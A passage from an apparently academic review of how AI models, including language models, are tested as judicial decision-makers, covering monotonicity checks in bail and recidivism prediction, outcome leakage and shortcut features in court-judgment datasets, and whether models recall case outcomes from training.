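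A real bail file contains more than seven items. In Utah, a judge makes the first decision on release from paper files alone, according to *Triage Score* (2026). The judge reads the charges and a police officer's sworn account of the reasons to believe that the person committed the offence, and can search the person's criminal history online. Some judges in the Utah experiment also received a risk score. An extra conviction might change how a model reads the officer's account, so a full file gives the model more ways to treat a worse record more leniently than a list of numbers does. The 5% figure for GPT-3.5-turbo would therefore probably be higher with realistic files.

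A model that rarely changes its answer will also have few violations. If GPT-3.5-turbo had refused bail to nearly all the defendants and their altered versions, it could rarely have broken the rule. The tester should report the share of defendants the model releases alongside the violations, and check that a much worse record eventually leads to a refusal.

*Responsiveness Verification* (2025) presents a method for examining the opposite problem, predictions that no change can alter. One application is to a simple statistical model that predicts whether each of 29,400 people released from prison will be arrested again within three years. The method uses hypothetical actions that clear a person's criminal history. If someone's prediction stayed the same even with a clean record, the model would satisfy the ordering rule for that person but give no weight to a material fact.

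### The same fault in simpler models

Before the bail experiment, Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2022), in *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models*, ran ordering checks on two small classifiers, a neural network and a decision tree. They had trained both on the COMPAS data to sort people into low, medium or high risk of reoffending.

The researchers wrote a programming language, Nomos, for stating rules of this kind, and a program that generates and runs the tests. To test the felony rule, the program drew a real defendant from the test data, added between one and ten felonies up to a total of 20, and checked whether the predicted risk fell. The 12 rules covered an increase and a decrease in each of six features. The program tested each rule 5,000 times with each of ten random seeds. The table gives the average number of distinct violations per 5,000 tests.

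| Feature changed | Network, increased | Network, decreased | Tree, increased | Tree, decreased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felonies | 42.9 | 0 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Misdemeanours | 619.7 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prior offences | 0.5 | 0 | 90.0 | 97.2 |
| Other offences | 289.0 | 3.0 | 91.1 | 8.0 |
| Marked as a violent reoffender | 0.9 | 0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Marked as a reoffender | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the program added misdemeanours, the network lowered its risk category in 12% of tests, but removing them almost never raised it. This is probably because adding many offences creates records unlike any in the training data, so the network's training doesn't guide its predictions, while removing offences usually produces an ordinary record. The zeros in the last row don't show that either model handles this feature correctly, because Christakis and colleagues found that it almost never affected the predictions.

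The network was slightly more accurate than the tree (74% against 72%) but had more than three times as many violations (960 against 295). Christakis and colleagues point out that accuracy does not determine whether a model follows such rules. Fluri and colleagues cite this study as a similar experiment and conclude that very different kinds of model can make the same mistake. GPT-3.5-turbo's lower violation rate doesn't show that it was better, because the earlier test often added many offences at once and the later one made small changes.

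A second form of ordering compares kinds of offence instead of numbers. If $f(m, v)$ is the predicted risk for someone with $m$ misdemeanours and $v$ felonies, then one more felony should count for at least as much as one more misdemeanour:

$$f(m, v+1) \ge f(m+1, v).$$

*Monotonicity for AI ethics and society* (2023) reports a model trained on the COMPAS data that rated people with two misdemeanours as riskier than people with two felonies. *How to address monotonicity for model risk management?* (2023) argues that if a felony counts for less, a person about to commit a misdemeanour has a reason to commit a felony instead. In its tests, models that let features interact could satisfy weaker forms of the rule that a felony should count for more than a misdemeanour, but still break the strict form for people with many offences.

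Before training a small model, its developers can design it so that a worse criminal record never leads to a more lenient decision, and both of these works propose ways to do so. A court that rents a large language model usually cannot do this, so it has to test the model for violations or add a separate program to catch them.

The COMPAS tool may have had a related problem. People with long criminal histories sometimes received low scores, according to *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018). This is weaker evidence than changing only the record in a single case, because real people also differ in other ways. The same analysis found that COMPAS may depend on age in a complicated way, so an older person with a long record might properly score below a young person with a short one.

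### Tests of newer models

Most recent studies of AI in bail, reoffending and sentencing have not measured whether a worse record ever leads to a more lenient decision. The study that comes closest is *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026), which tested a transformer, the type of network behind language models, trained on court cases. It replaced one feature of a case at a time and recorded how the predicted probabilities changed. Changing the number of prior cases had the largest effect, shifting the probabilities by an average of 0.32 percentage points, compared with 0.17 for age. When the number was high, the model was less likely to predict release without bail and more likely to predict that the defendant was in custody.

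The average effect is in the right direction, but a worse record could still lead to a more lenient decision in individual cases. The developers also built the model to predict what courts did, so to be accurate it would have to copy any judge who treated a worse record more leniently.

Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, asked GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Mistral NeMo whether 1,000 of the Broward County defendants would commit another crime within two years. The descriptions were nearly the same as in the bail experiment. All three predicted reoffending more often than the 47.6% rate in the data, and none was more accurate than lay people. The researchers varied the defendant's race and photograph, not the criminal record, but their result affects how a tester should read an ordering check. If a model already predicts that most people will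 reoffend, a longer record can change fewer of its answers.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) reports that every model tested came closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges themselves did. A model could do this and still give the longer sentence to the less serious of two similar cases. The inconsistency measure that Hu and colleagues used on Chinese cases doesn't record whether a change made the outcome harsher or more lenient either.

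Outside law, *IDEA* (2026) measured how often current language models rate an outcome as less likely when a case has more factors in its favor. The researchers used 7,680 pairs of cases in which one case had all the favorable factors of the other and at least one more. They asked models from the Qwen 3 family to rate how likely the outcome was in each case on a scale of seven verbal levels. The models rated the outcome as at least as likely in the stronger case in 87.6% of pairs, and as less likely in the rest, about one pair in eight. Scores ranged from 80.8% to 94.2% across combinations of model and dataset, and larger models did better.

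The rate of one in eight is well above the rate per comparison in the bail experiment, but a seven-level scale also shows small inconsistencies that a yes-or-no answer would hide. If this carried over to law, a system that assigned risk levels or sentences in months would favor the defendant with the worse record more often than one that only recommended granting or refusing bail. Courts should not assume that the low rate of reversals in 2023 would hold for scores and sentences.

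### Why the question was about bail

Earlier researchers had asked people and language models whether the defendants would reoffend. Fluri and colleagues asked about bail instead, because the ordering rule requires the correct answers to follow the same order. They considered it plainly unfair to grant someone bail because of an extra crime, but thought it possible, though unlikely, that beyond some number of crimes, one more would lower the true probability of reoffending.

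Other studies give reasons to take that doubt seriously. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o-mini judged which defendants were most likely to reoffend. The model relied mainly on past arrests and convictions, which often predict reoffending but did not in that group. A model that followed the ordering rule there would have been consistent but would not have predicted well.

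The record of who reoffended is also imperfect. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), which examines a risk tool used in Catalan prisons, notes that a return to prison does not always mean a new offence. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025), which analyses New York bail decisions, points out that a detained defendant cannot commit pretrial misconduct. If a worse charge keeps someone in jail longer, that person has less time to be arrested again, so the recorded rearrest rate may fall as the charges get more serious.

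Fluri and colleagues also tested predictions of reoffending and found similar inconsistencies. These count as errors only if the true probability of reoffending rises as the criminal record gets worse.

Choosing bail does not entirely remove the difficulty. Judges decide bail partly by predicting whether a defendant will miss court or get into trouble, so if an extra conviction lowered those risks, a judge who relied only on prediction would have a reason to be more lenient. The ordering rule for bail therefore rests on the principle that nobody should gain from having committed another crime. Few lawyers would reject this principle, but it is a claim about fairness and does not follow from the statistics.

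### Where the law itself breaks the order

Limits on sentences flatten the order without reversing it. Chen and colleagues encode each criminal provision as a range from a minimum $L$ to a maximum $U$, with aggravating and mitigating facts moving the range up or down. Some sentencing models apply such limits directly. *Adaptive Sentencing Prediction with Guaranteed Accuracy and Legal Interpretability* (2025), for instance, uses functions that level off at the edges of the statutory range. In the simplest version, if $r$ is the sentence that the facts would suggest without any limits, the sentence is

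$$y = \min(U, \max(L, r)).$$

As $r$ rises, $y$ rises or stays the same. For example, a defendant already facing the maximum sentence gets the same sentence after one more aggravating fact. A test that required a strictly longer sentence would wrongly count this as an error, so the ordering rule is worded "no more lenient" rather than "harsher".

In a Chinese fraud case from *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026), 50,000 yuan counted as a "huge" amount under Hunan province's guidelines, which put the sentence between three and ten years. The defendant had confessed and the victim had forgiven him, so the correct sentence was the three-year minimum. A further mitigating fact would have made no difference unless a separate rule allowed the court to go below that minimum. The amount that counts as huge depends on local guidelines, so a tester who changed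 both the province and the amount could no longer be sure which version of the case was worse.

Eligibility rules can produce a true reversal, although they usually preserve the order because people with worse records are the ones who fail the conditions. Kentucky, for example, has had a programme that releases all defendants who meet certain conditions. But suppose a county runs a treatment court that accepts only people facing felony charges. Daniel Reed, who stole a $900 laptop, faces a misdemeanour and goes to jail for a month. If the laptop had been worth $1,100, he would have faced a felony charge and could have entered the treatment court and avoided jail. An AI adjudicator that followed these rules would correctly break the ordering rule by treating the more serious theft more leniently.

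Alternatives to bail create a similar problem. In 2016, New York City began encouraging judges to release some defendants under supervision instead of requiring bail. If a judge sets a small bail for one defendant and orders supervision for another with a slightly worse record, the first may stay in jail because he cannot pay, while the second goes home. The judge was more lenient to the second defendant if we compare what happened to the two men, but perhaps not if we compare the orders.

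A tester can avoid most of these exceptions by choosing which output to compare. In the treatment-court example, the offence Reed is guilty of still gets more serious as the price rises, and only the jail time falls. Where changing the output doesn't help, the tester has to leave out any pair of records that falls on either side of an eligibility threshold. Fluri and colleagues' question named no state and described no programme, so these exceptions are unlikely to justify the model's reversals.

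## Can a model predict the outcome from clues that have no legal weight?

A model can predict the outcome even from paragraph numbers. In *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained a model on a dataset published by Chalkidis and colleagues to predict whether the Court had found a violation. The model's macro F1 on new cases was 81 out of 100, but it fell to 51 when the researchers deleted only the paragraph numbers from those cases. Tossing a coin would score about 49.

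The numbers predicted the result because of how the Court writes its decisions. It rejects some applications as *inadmissible*, for example because the applicant missed a deadline, without examining whether the state violated anyone's rights. The collection counts these as "no violation". They lack the section on procedure that comes before the facts in other cases, so the numbering of their facts starts lower. Nearly all of them also open with a standard sentence giving the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer.

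About 2,600 of the 7,000 training cases were inadmissible, which is roughly three quarters of the cases marked "no violation". A program that recognised them by these signs, then predicted "no violation" for them and a violation for every other case, would be right on about 87% of the training cases without considering any legal question.

### Leaked outcomes and shortcuts

The paragraph numbers are an example of *outcome leakage*, which is information that appears in the text only because a court has already decided the case. A *shortcut feature* also helps a model predict the outcome without carrying legal weight, but it doesn't depend on the decision. One example is the country that an applicant complains about. The Court finds certain violations more often against a few states, so the state's name helps a model predict the outcome, but no judge should rule against a government because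 of which government it is. The level of the court, which lengthened sentences in the Chinese tests, is probably another shortcut feature. A tester can tell leakage from a shortcut by checking whether the clue was available before the decision.

The facts can leak the outcome in ways that are much harder to spot than a paragraph number. The Court's staff draft the statement of facts while the case is in progress and finish it only after the judges have decided. The human-rights lawyer on Santosh's team observed that the Court may highlight the failures of national authorities when it finds a violation, and their efforts to comply when it doesn't. The choice of facts can therefore point to the result even if every sentence is true.

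In France, the drafting style of a decision can reveal its outcome. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) reports that the Cour de cassation, the country's highest court for civil and criminal cases, introduces an argument with "alors selon le moyen que" when it rejects the appeal and with "alors que" when it overturns the lower court. Models in two 2017 studies reached F1 scores of 97 and 99 on 126,000 of this court's decisions, and Zambrano suspects that they were detecting drafting habits like this one.

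### Identifying, categorising and forecasting

*Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols, 2023) separates three tasks that researchers had all called prediction. The tasks differ in what the model reads.

| Task | Text the model reads | What a high score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the outcome | The whole judgment, including the result | The model can find the result in the text |
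| Categorising by outcome | The judgment with the result removed | The remaining text, written after the decision, matches the result |
| Forecasting the outcome | Documents from before the decision | The model can predict what a court will do |

Identifying the outcomes of decided cases is useful. In *Automatically Identifying Eviction Cases and Outcomes Within Case Law of Dutch Courts*, Medvedeva, Dam and colleagues tried it as a replacement for manual data collection. But identifying an outcome is not predicting it, and categorising cases by outcome is only slightly closer to prediction.

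*Legal Judgment Prediction: If You Are Going to Do It, Do It Right* (Medvedeva and McBride, 2023) surveyed more than 150 papers and found that only about 7% predicted court decisions as they claimed to. The other papers' scores may be correct, but most don't show how well a model would work for a lawyer deciding whether to bring a case, who has no judgment to give it.

The survey describes the field in 2023, before most of the tests on large language models. Those tests often start from published judgments too. For example, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's summaries of American appeals came from the courts' own opinions. The summaries seem to have revealed little about the outcomes, because the models that read them sided with the court only about half the time.

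### Training a model to ignore the clues

Santosh and colleagues also tried to stop their models from using irrelevant clues. To find single words that predicted the outcome, they trained a small decision tree, which sorts cases by a short series of questions about which words appear. They deleted the words the tree picked out, trained a new tree and repeated the process. The lawyer on the team then marked the words on the resulting list that had no legal bearing, which takes much less time than marking up hundreds of cases.

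They added the state and the length of the facts, two clues that are not single words. Length is a clue because the Court needs fewer facts to dismiss an inadmissible application.

The next step was *adversarial training*. One part of the network, $F$, turns the text $x$ into a set of numbers, and a classifier $C$ uses these numbers to predict the outcome $y$. For each clue $k$, the researchers added a second classifier $D_k$, which tries to guess the clue $y_k$ from the same numbers. If $L$ is the size of a prediction error, the main network learns to minimise

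$$L(C(F(x)), y) - \sum_k \lambda_k\, L(D_k(F(x)), y_k),$$

while each $D_k$ learns to make its own error as small as possible. The minus sign rewards $F$ for numbers from which $D_k$ cannot recover the clue, and $\lambda_k$ sets how much this counts. If $D_k$ can't tell from the numbers which state was involved, $C$ probably can't use the state either.

To check whether the models had moved closer to legal reasoning, the researchers estimated how much each paragraph contributed to a prediction. If an expert had marked ten paragraphs of a case as relevant, the researchers counted how many of them were among the model's top ten. The table gives this agreement as a percentage for two tasks. In the first, the model predicts whether the Court found any violation. In the second, which excludes inadmissible cases, the model is told which articles the applicant invoked and predicts which of them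 the state had violated.

| Model | Any violation: macro F1 | Any violation: agreement | Invoked articles: macro F1 | Invoked articles: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 81.2 | 29.7 | 68.2 | 41.4 |
| Paragraph numbers removed | 82.7 | 31.5 | 67.3 | 41.9 |
| Numbers removed, all three clues suppressed | 81.5 | 34.5 | 69.3 | 44.9 |
| Paragraphs picked at random | – | 28.2 | – | 36.7 |

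The models' accuracy hardly changed, so they did not need the clues to reach the same scores. Agreement with the expert improved, but was only about 3 points higher than after removing the numbers alone. With 50 expert-marked cases for each task, that gain is statistically significant for the first task (p = 0.013) but not for the second (p = 0.071). The original model's agreement with the expert on the first task was barely above chance, but a lawyer who saw only its score of 81 would have had no reason to suspect that it was relying on the wrong paragraphs.

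Even the best models still shared fewer than half their paragraphs with the expert, and Santosh and colleagues suspect there were other clues their method couldn't find. In a related task, decision trees predicted which articles the applicant had invoked. Deleting the most predictive words made little difference, because other words on the same topic took their place.

Suppressing a clue can also remove information a judge would want. When the researchers suppressed only the state, macro F1 fell by up to 2 points on all four of their tasks. Some of that loss may be appropriate, since nationality is no reason to find a violation. But some problems, such as overcrowded prisons, are common in particular states, and a model that can't tell the states apart may be worse at recognising those problems.

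### Does it matter who the judge is?

Zambrano tested whether a judge's identity helps to predict where a child will live after the parents separate. The French Civil Code lists factors to consider but doesn't rank them, so judges have wide discretion. He collected 18,937 rulings on individual children from 10,306 appeal cases. The child lived mainly with the mother in 67% of the rulings, with the father in 22%, and with both parents in 10%.

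Llama 3.3, a language model with 70 billion parameters, extracted a fixed list of facts from each judgment. These included what each parent had asked for, the child's wishes, any history of abuse, and the parents' jobs and housing. Simpler programs then learned to predict the outcome from this list. France makes it a crime to use judges' names to profile them, so Zambrano replaced each name with a dictionary word before linking it to the outcomes.

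For each of the 13 judges with more than 300 rulings, Zambrano trained a *specialist* model on that judge's rulings alone. He also trained a *generalist* on 11,975 rulings by judges outside this group, then tested both kinds of model on unseen rulings by the 13 judges. He repeated this with three standard learning methods.

| Learning method | Judges whose specialist beat the generalist, of 13 | Specialists' average lead in macro F1 |
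|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 13 | 5 points |
| XGBoost | 9 | 3 points |
| Support vector classifier | 9 | 6 points |

The specialists won although each had seen only a few hundred rulings. If the two kinds of model were equally good, the specialists would be extremely unlikely to win all 13 comparisons, but they would win 9 or more about 13% of the time. These win counts are fairer than the most striking comparison in Zambrano's summary, which sets a specialist's 92.9 against the generalist's 82.6. Those two scores come from different test cases, and the specialist's rests on only 63 rulings. In a second run, that judge's specialist scored 86.5, and the generalist scored 88.6 on the same judge's cases.

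The specialists may also have had an unfair advantage. The data contain one ruling per child, so a case about three siblings appears three times. Siblings have the same parents, with the same jobs and homes, and will often get the same outcome. Each test set contains almost exactly a fifth of the judge's rulings, which suggests that Zambrano divided the data by child rather than by family. If so, a specialist's training data would often have included siblings of children in its test set, while the generalist's would not, because it was trained on other judges' cases. This could account for some or even most of the lead.

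Some of what the specialists learned may be specific to the court rather than the judge. The random forest specialist trained on one judge who had sat in Caen scored 83.1 on the cases of another judge there. On the same cases, the second judge's own specialist scored 82.7 and the generalist scored 79.6.

Outcome leakage is possible here too. Zambrano chose facts that the parties would know before the decision, but he used Llama to extract them from the finished judgments, where the judge may mention a child's wishes mainly when they support the result. He checked the outcomes Llama extracted against 500 hand-labelled rulings, but he didn't check the facts. However, removing the facts about the parents' behaviour, such as neglect or fitness to raise a child, hardly changed the scores, so the judge's assessment of the parents probably wasn't revealing the outcome. The requests and the child's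 wishes mattered most.

American data avoid some of these problems. Federal district courts assign cases to judges at random, so one judge's cases should on average be no stronger than another's. Mahari and Lera (2024), in *Early Career Citations Capture Judicial Idiosyncrasies and Predict Judgments*, studied 112,312 civil lawsuits and found that the types of case each judge received were almost always consistent with random assignment. They then predicted who would win without using the facts. Their models used the type of case, the date, the region and details about the judge, such as experience, workload and the party of the appointing president. On test sets in which plaintiffs won exactly half the time, the models were right in 56% to 65% of cases, depending on the type of case. The region and date account for some of this accuracy, but in civil-rights cases the most useful clue was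 how often the judge had sided with plaintiffs before.

Zambrano cites a 2020 study by Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling that predicted the outcomes of human-rights cases with 65% accuracy from the judges' surnames alone. The judge elected for the state concerned normally sits on the case, so the surnames may have partly indicated which country was involved.

In a more recent audit of asylum decisions, Zambrano, Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta (2025) found that the judge's identity and the hearing date helped their model more than the legal grounds for asylum did. The model's F1 score was 89.8 on all the cases and 93.8 on a subset decided by six judges who granted asylum either very often or very rarely. The increase is to be expected, since knowing which of those six judges heard a case nearly settles the outcome. A model built to predict outcomes can legitimately use the judge's identity, but an AI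 adjudicator that learned the same pattern would be copying an unfairness. In the six-judge subset, vulnerable applicants such as minors came disproportionately before the judges who rarely granted asylum, and vulnerable applicants who came before the other judges did substantially better.

### What the clues do to an invariance test

If a file reveals the outcome, an unstable model can look perfectly stable. Suppose a model decides theft cases by adding up points and convicts when the total is above zero. In a test on 200 files, the facts contribute between −2 and +2 points, spread evenly. The model is also biased, so replacing the defendant's name with a certain other name lowers the total by 1 point. If nothing else in the files affects the total, the new name flips every verdict whose total was between 0 and 1, which is 50 verdicts, or a quarter of the test.

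Now suppose that a clerk wrote the files after the trials and called the defendant "the offender" after a conviction and "the former suspect" after an acquittal. The model has learned to add 4 points for the first phrase and subtract 4 for the second. Every total is now at least 2 points from zero, so losing 1 point never changes the verdict. The tester would report a flip rate of zero and 100% accuracy in matching the court's verdicts. But the file of a defendant awaiting trial would contain neither phrase, so on new files the model would again flip a quarter of its verdicts.

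A shortcut can have the same effect. Suppose instead that the files contain no leaked phrases, but 80 of them come from the district of Riverside, where judges usually acquit. The model subtracts 3 points whenever "Riverside" appears in a file.

| What the model uses besides the facts | Edit | Verdicts that flip, of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | New defendant's name | 50 |
| Phrases written after the trial | New defendant's name | 0 |
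| The district "Riverside" | New defendant's name | 30 |
| The district "Riverside" | "Riverside" replaced by another district | 40 |

The bias against the new name is the same in the first three rows, but the test detects it fully only in the first. In the third row, the model acquits everyone from Riverside regardless of name, so only the other 120 files can flip. In the fourth row, by contrast, removing "Riverside" turns half of the 80 acquittals into convictions, although the district has no bearing on guilt. A test that changed only names would miss these flips.

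Leaked clues can cause flips as well, if the edit happens to remove or add one. Santosh and colleagues inserted the word "represented", which belongs to the standard opening sentence of inadmissible cases, into cases where the Court had found a violation, and their models' predictions flipped. (At one point they link the word to violations, but this result and their account of the opening sentence both indicate the opposite.)

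This may also partly explain why most of the flips in Fluri and colleagues' targeted paraphrasing test went towards "violation". If the classifier used a case's opening sentence as a sign that the case was inadmissible, a paraphrase such as "whose lawyer was" could have removed that sign. Comparing the flips in admissible and inadmissible cases would show whether this is the cause.

### How to check for the clues

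The easiest check is to give a program only the suspected clues and see how well it predicts the outcome. If the length of the text and the name of the state predict the outcome nearly as well as the full facts do, a high score is weak evidence of legal reasoning. Santosh and colleagues recommend simple word-based models for this check, and in their tests a decision tree that used only single words could come close to a BERT model.

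The model's score collapsed when the paragraph numbers were deleted only from the test cases, which showed that it relied on them. When they were deleted from the training cases as well, the new model scored 82.7, so a model could do without them. A court buying a finished system can't retrain it, so it needs the check that changes only the test cases. Deleting the numbers also made the files look unlike anything the model had seen in training, which may account for some of the collapse, so it would be useful to test with random numbers in their place too. Masking works only for clues that someone has thought of, and it can't undo the selection of facts.

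Splitting the data by date means training on older cases and testing on newer ones. A random split lets a model use a judge's rulings from 2016 to "predict" one from 2010. But Chalkidis and colleagues' collection was already in date order, and the paragraph numbers still revealed the outcome because the Court kept writing its decisions the same way. A score can also drop after a split by date for reasons other than losing irrelevant clues. Medvedeva, Ustun and colleagues point out in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications of the European Court of Human Rights* (2021) that the law and society may have changed in the meantime. Related rulings, such as those on siblings, should stay on the same side of the split.

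The most reliable way to prevent leakage is to use documents that the parties or the court wrote before the decision. Medvedeva, Ustun and colleagues did this for human-rights applications and, as Santosh and colleagues report, found that forecasting outcomes was harder than categorising decided cases. Such documents are harder to collect, and those written by a party are one-sided, but an AI adjudicator would have to work with them.

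Using only early documents doesn't remove shortcuts, because the judge, the court and the state appear in them too. The tester can change these clues directly, for example by moving the case to another district, and count the verdicts that flip. The change has to leave the governing law the same, which is easy for two districts of one state and much harder for two countries. Early documents also don't help if a language model's training data described the outcome.

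## Is the model judging the case or remembering how it ended?

Language models are trained on enormous collections of text that include many published court judgments. A model given the file of a decided case may therefore repeat the outcome from its training data, whatever the file contains. The latest models have learned enough case law to make this *recall* a serious possibility. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, gave ten models only the citation of an American case, and the best model picked the court's holding from five options 74% of the time. The main experiments on AI verdicts nevertheless show little sign of recall, though few of them tested for it directly.

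### How memory distorts an invariance test

Memorization can make a model look more consistent than it is, just as a leaked outcome can. If a model has memorized that the appellant won a well-known case, it will return the same verdict however a tester rewords the facts or reorders the evidence. The same edits might often change its verdict in an unfamiliar case.

Recall can also make an irrelevant edit look influential. If a party's name is the model's cue for remembering the outcome, replacing it forces the model to decide from the facts, and the verdict changes wherever the model's own judgment differs from the court's. The tester would conclude that the model is sensitive to names and might suspect prejudice against the new one, although any unfamiliar name would have had the same effect.

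Consistent answers don't prove that a model remembers a case, even if training on test material makes a model more consistent. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) describes an assumption by Dong and colleagues that it does, because such training concentrates the model's probabilities on the answers it has seen. In *A Noise Audit of LLM Reasoning in Legal Decisions*, Ng, Reese and Zeneli (2025) gave two models 40 US Supreme Court cases with the real party names and the year, and asked each model 20 times per case whether to rule for the first party. They expected the models to know the cases from training. Llama 3.3 gave the same answer in all 20 runs of every case, and a DeepSeek model gave its usual answer in 98.5% of runs. But Llama matched the Court in only 47.5% of the cases, and the DeepSeek model in 45%. Always ruling for the first party would have matched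 the Court in 70%, since that party won 28 of the 40 cases.

So something other than accurate memory kept the models' verdicts steady. This was a small hackathon project, and the prompt told the models not to use information from after the year of the case, which may have discouraged recall.

### Which cases do models know?

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024), the first large study of what language models can recall about individual cases, found that they recalled little. The researchers asked four models, including GPT-4, more than 800,000 questions about American federal cases, drawing 5,000 cases at random from each of three levels of court. Across all the questions they could check against records, GPT-4 gave false answers 58% of the time and Llama 2 88% of the time. One task gave the model a case's name and citation and asked whether the court had affirmed or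 reversed the decision under appeal, and the models often got this wrong too.

The models' knowledge was uneven: they did better on newer cases, more prominent cases and cases from more prominent jurisdictions. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) also found in early experiments on human-rights cases that models had memorised cases, especially popular, heavily discussed ones.

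Models are most likely to remember the outcomes of landmark cases, because so much has been written about them. These cases are also the least like those an ordinary court decides, which hardly anyone writes about. A model could therefore pass an invariance test on landmark cases from memory but fail it on the disputes it would actually have to decide.

### Asking with the name alone, and without the name

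The simplest test for recall is to give the model the case's name without the facts and ask how it ended. A good score can only come from memory or guessing, so the tester needs to know how well guessing would do. Models may have a default answer. Dahl and colleagues found that the models they tested tended to answer "yes" when asked whether a case existed. If 70% of the appeals in the test failed, a model that always answered "affirmed" would score 70% without remembering anything.

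The opposite test keeps the facts and changes the names, as Arvin did with the CaseHOLD questions about what an earlier court had held. Demir ran both tests on the same questions. GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, rewrote 500 of the passages with invented case names and citations, and an automatic check rejected 94 rewrites, mostly for changing too much of the text. In a third version, Demir deleted the citation of the case in question. The table shows accuracy on the remaining 406 questions for six of the ten models. One of them, pplx-decider, returns a probability for each option instead of writing text.

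| Model | Original passage | Invented names | Citation deleted | Citation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.7% | 85.5% | 83.5% | 74.4% |
| pplx-decider | 90.1% | 89.4% | 87.7% | 71.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78.6% | 76.6% | 77.6% | 53.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78.1% | 76.1% | 75.6% | 50.0% |
| Mistral Small | 73.4% | 67.7% | 71.9% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.7% | 67.5% | 68.2% | 34.7% |

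Guessing would score 20%, so even GPT-4o-mini did better than chance from the citation alone. Some of that advantage may come from inference. A case called "United States v. Wright-Barker" is probably about a crime, so a model could rule out a holding about insurance without having read the judgment. Showing the models an invented citation with the same options would measure how much such hints raise the score.

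All ten models lost between 0.5 and 5.7 points of accuracy when the names changed. This probably isn't because the new names kept the models from remembering the cases. If it were, the five models that recalled the most from the citation alone should have lost more than the other five, but they lost 2.0 points on average and the others lost 3.2. It seems more likely that the rewriting made some passages harder to follow, and that this affected weaker models more.

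Demir concludes that models know much of the case law but do not depend on that knowledge. This is a fair conclusion for the CaseHOLD questions, where the passage usually contains enough to identify the right holding and memory adds little. In a close appeal, the facts leave the result open, so a remembered outcome could decide the model's answer. The CaseHOLD results are therefore only weak evidence that models reach verdicts without relying on memory.

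### Separating recall from sensitivity to names

Combining the two tests shows how much of a flip rate comes from recall. Suppose a tester has 400 decided appeals and has chosen them so that the appellant won exactly half. Any fixed answer, and any random guess, will then be right about 50% of the time. The model first sees only the name of each case and has to say who won. It is right on 240 of the 400, or 60%. If it guesses whenever it doesn't remember, the share of cases it remembers is

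$$k = \frac{a - g}{1 - g},$$

where $a$ is its score and $g$ is the score expected from guessing. Here $k$ is 0.2, or 80 cases. The 160 cases it got wrong are ones it doesn't remember, and the 240 it got right are a mixture of 80 remembered cases and 160 lucky guesses.

The model then decides every case from the full file, once with the real names and once with new ones.

| Answer when shown only the name | Cases | Verdicts that flip with new names | Flip rate |
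|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 160 | 16 | 10% |
| Right | 240 | 48 | 20% |
| All | 400 | 64 | 16% |

The flip rate without memory is 10% (first row), so the 160 lucky guesses would produce 16 of the 48 flips in the second row. The other 32 must come from the 80 remembered cases, a flip rate of 40%. In the remembered cases, the model was probably repeating the court's decision when it saw the real name. Without the name, it reached its own decision, which differed from the court's in those 32 cases.

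Although 16% of verdicts change in total, sensitivity to names can account for at most 10%, and for less once the tester subtracts the re-run baseline. If submitting the unedited file again flips 6% of the verdicts in the first row, about 4 points are left for the names. The baseline should come from the first row only, because remembered verdicts hardly vary between runs and including them would make it too low.

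Accuracy provides a cross-check. Flips that occur because the model no longer remembers the outcome all move away from the court's decision, while other flips should move toward and away from it about equally often. The model should therefore agree with the court in about 32 fewer cases when the names change.

The method has two weaknesses. First, a model may misremember a case and confidently name the wrong winner. Such a case is counted in the first row, which raises the flip rate and makes recall look smaller than it is. Second, a model may recognise a famous dispute from its facts alone, so the verdict doesn't flip when the names change. The tester can check for this by giving the model the renamed file and asking which real case it resembles. If the model identifies the case, the tester should also change the places, dates and other recognisable details, as long as the changes don't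 affect which law applies or whether a claim is out of time.

### Cases the model cannot have seen

A model cannot remember the outcome of a case decided after its training data ended. Raina and colleagues tried to use this by collecting 30 judgments on freedom of expression that the European Court of Human Rights published from April 2025 onwards. But their model, GPT-5.4, has training data up to 31 August 2025, so choosing recent judgments reduced the overlap with its training data without eliminating it.

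GPT-5.4 read the facts under three prompts and predicted whether the state had violated the right. On the 22 cases with reported results, it matched the Court 77% of the time with two of the prompts and 82% with the third. Always answering "violation" would also have scored 77%. A model that remembered most of the outcomes would have done much better, but a test with 22 cases can't rule out that GPT-5.4 remembered a few.

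Recent cases are scarce, so such tests tend to be small, and each new model makes some of the cases unusable. Also, by the time a human-rights case is finally decided, national courts have ruled on it and newspapers may have covered it, so a model's training data may describe the dispute even if it doesn't include the final result.

Comparing old cases with new ones allows larger samples, but newer cases may be harder. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) therefore compared models as well as dates. Nine models sorted court decisions from five European countries by features such as the type of court, the subject and, for France, the outcome. All nine were less accurate on decisions from 2025 onwards than on decisions up to 2023, by 0.3 to 3.0 points. If memory were the cause, the gap should be larger for models that could have seen only the older decisions. Two Llama models could not have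 seen any decisions from 2025, according to their published training cut-offs. Their accuracy fell by 2.4 and 2.1 points, compared with an average of 1.9 for the other seven, and that difference of about 0.4 points is well within the margin of error.

Ovcharov concludes that this limits how much memory could matter but doesn't rule it out. The limit applies mainly to sorting documents, because only the French part asked for an outcome. Remembering a judgment helps a model little in identifying which court wrote it, but much more in identifying who won.

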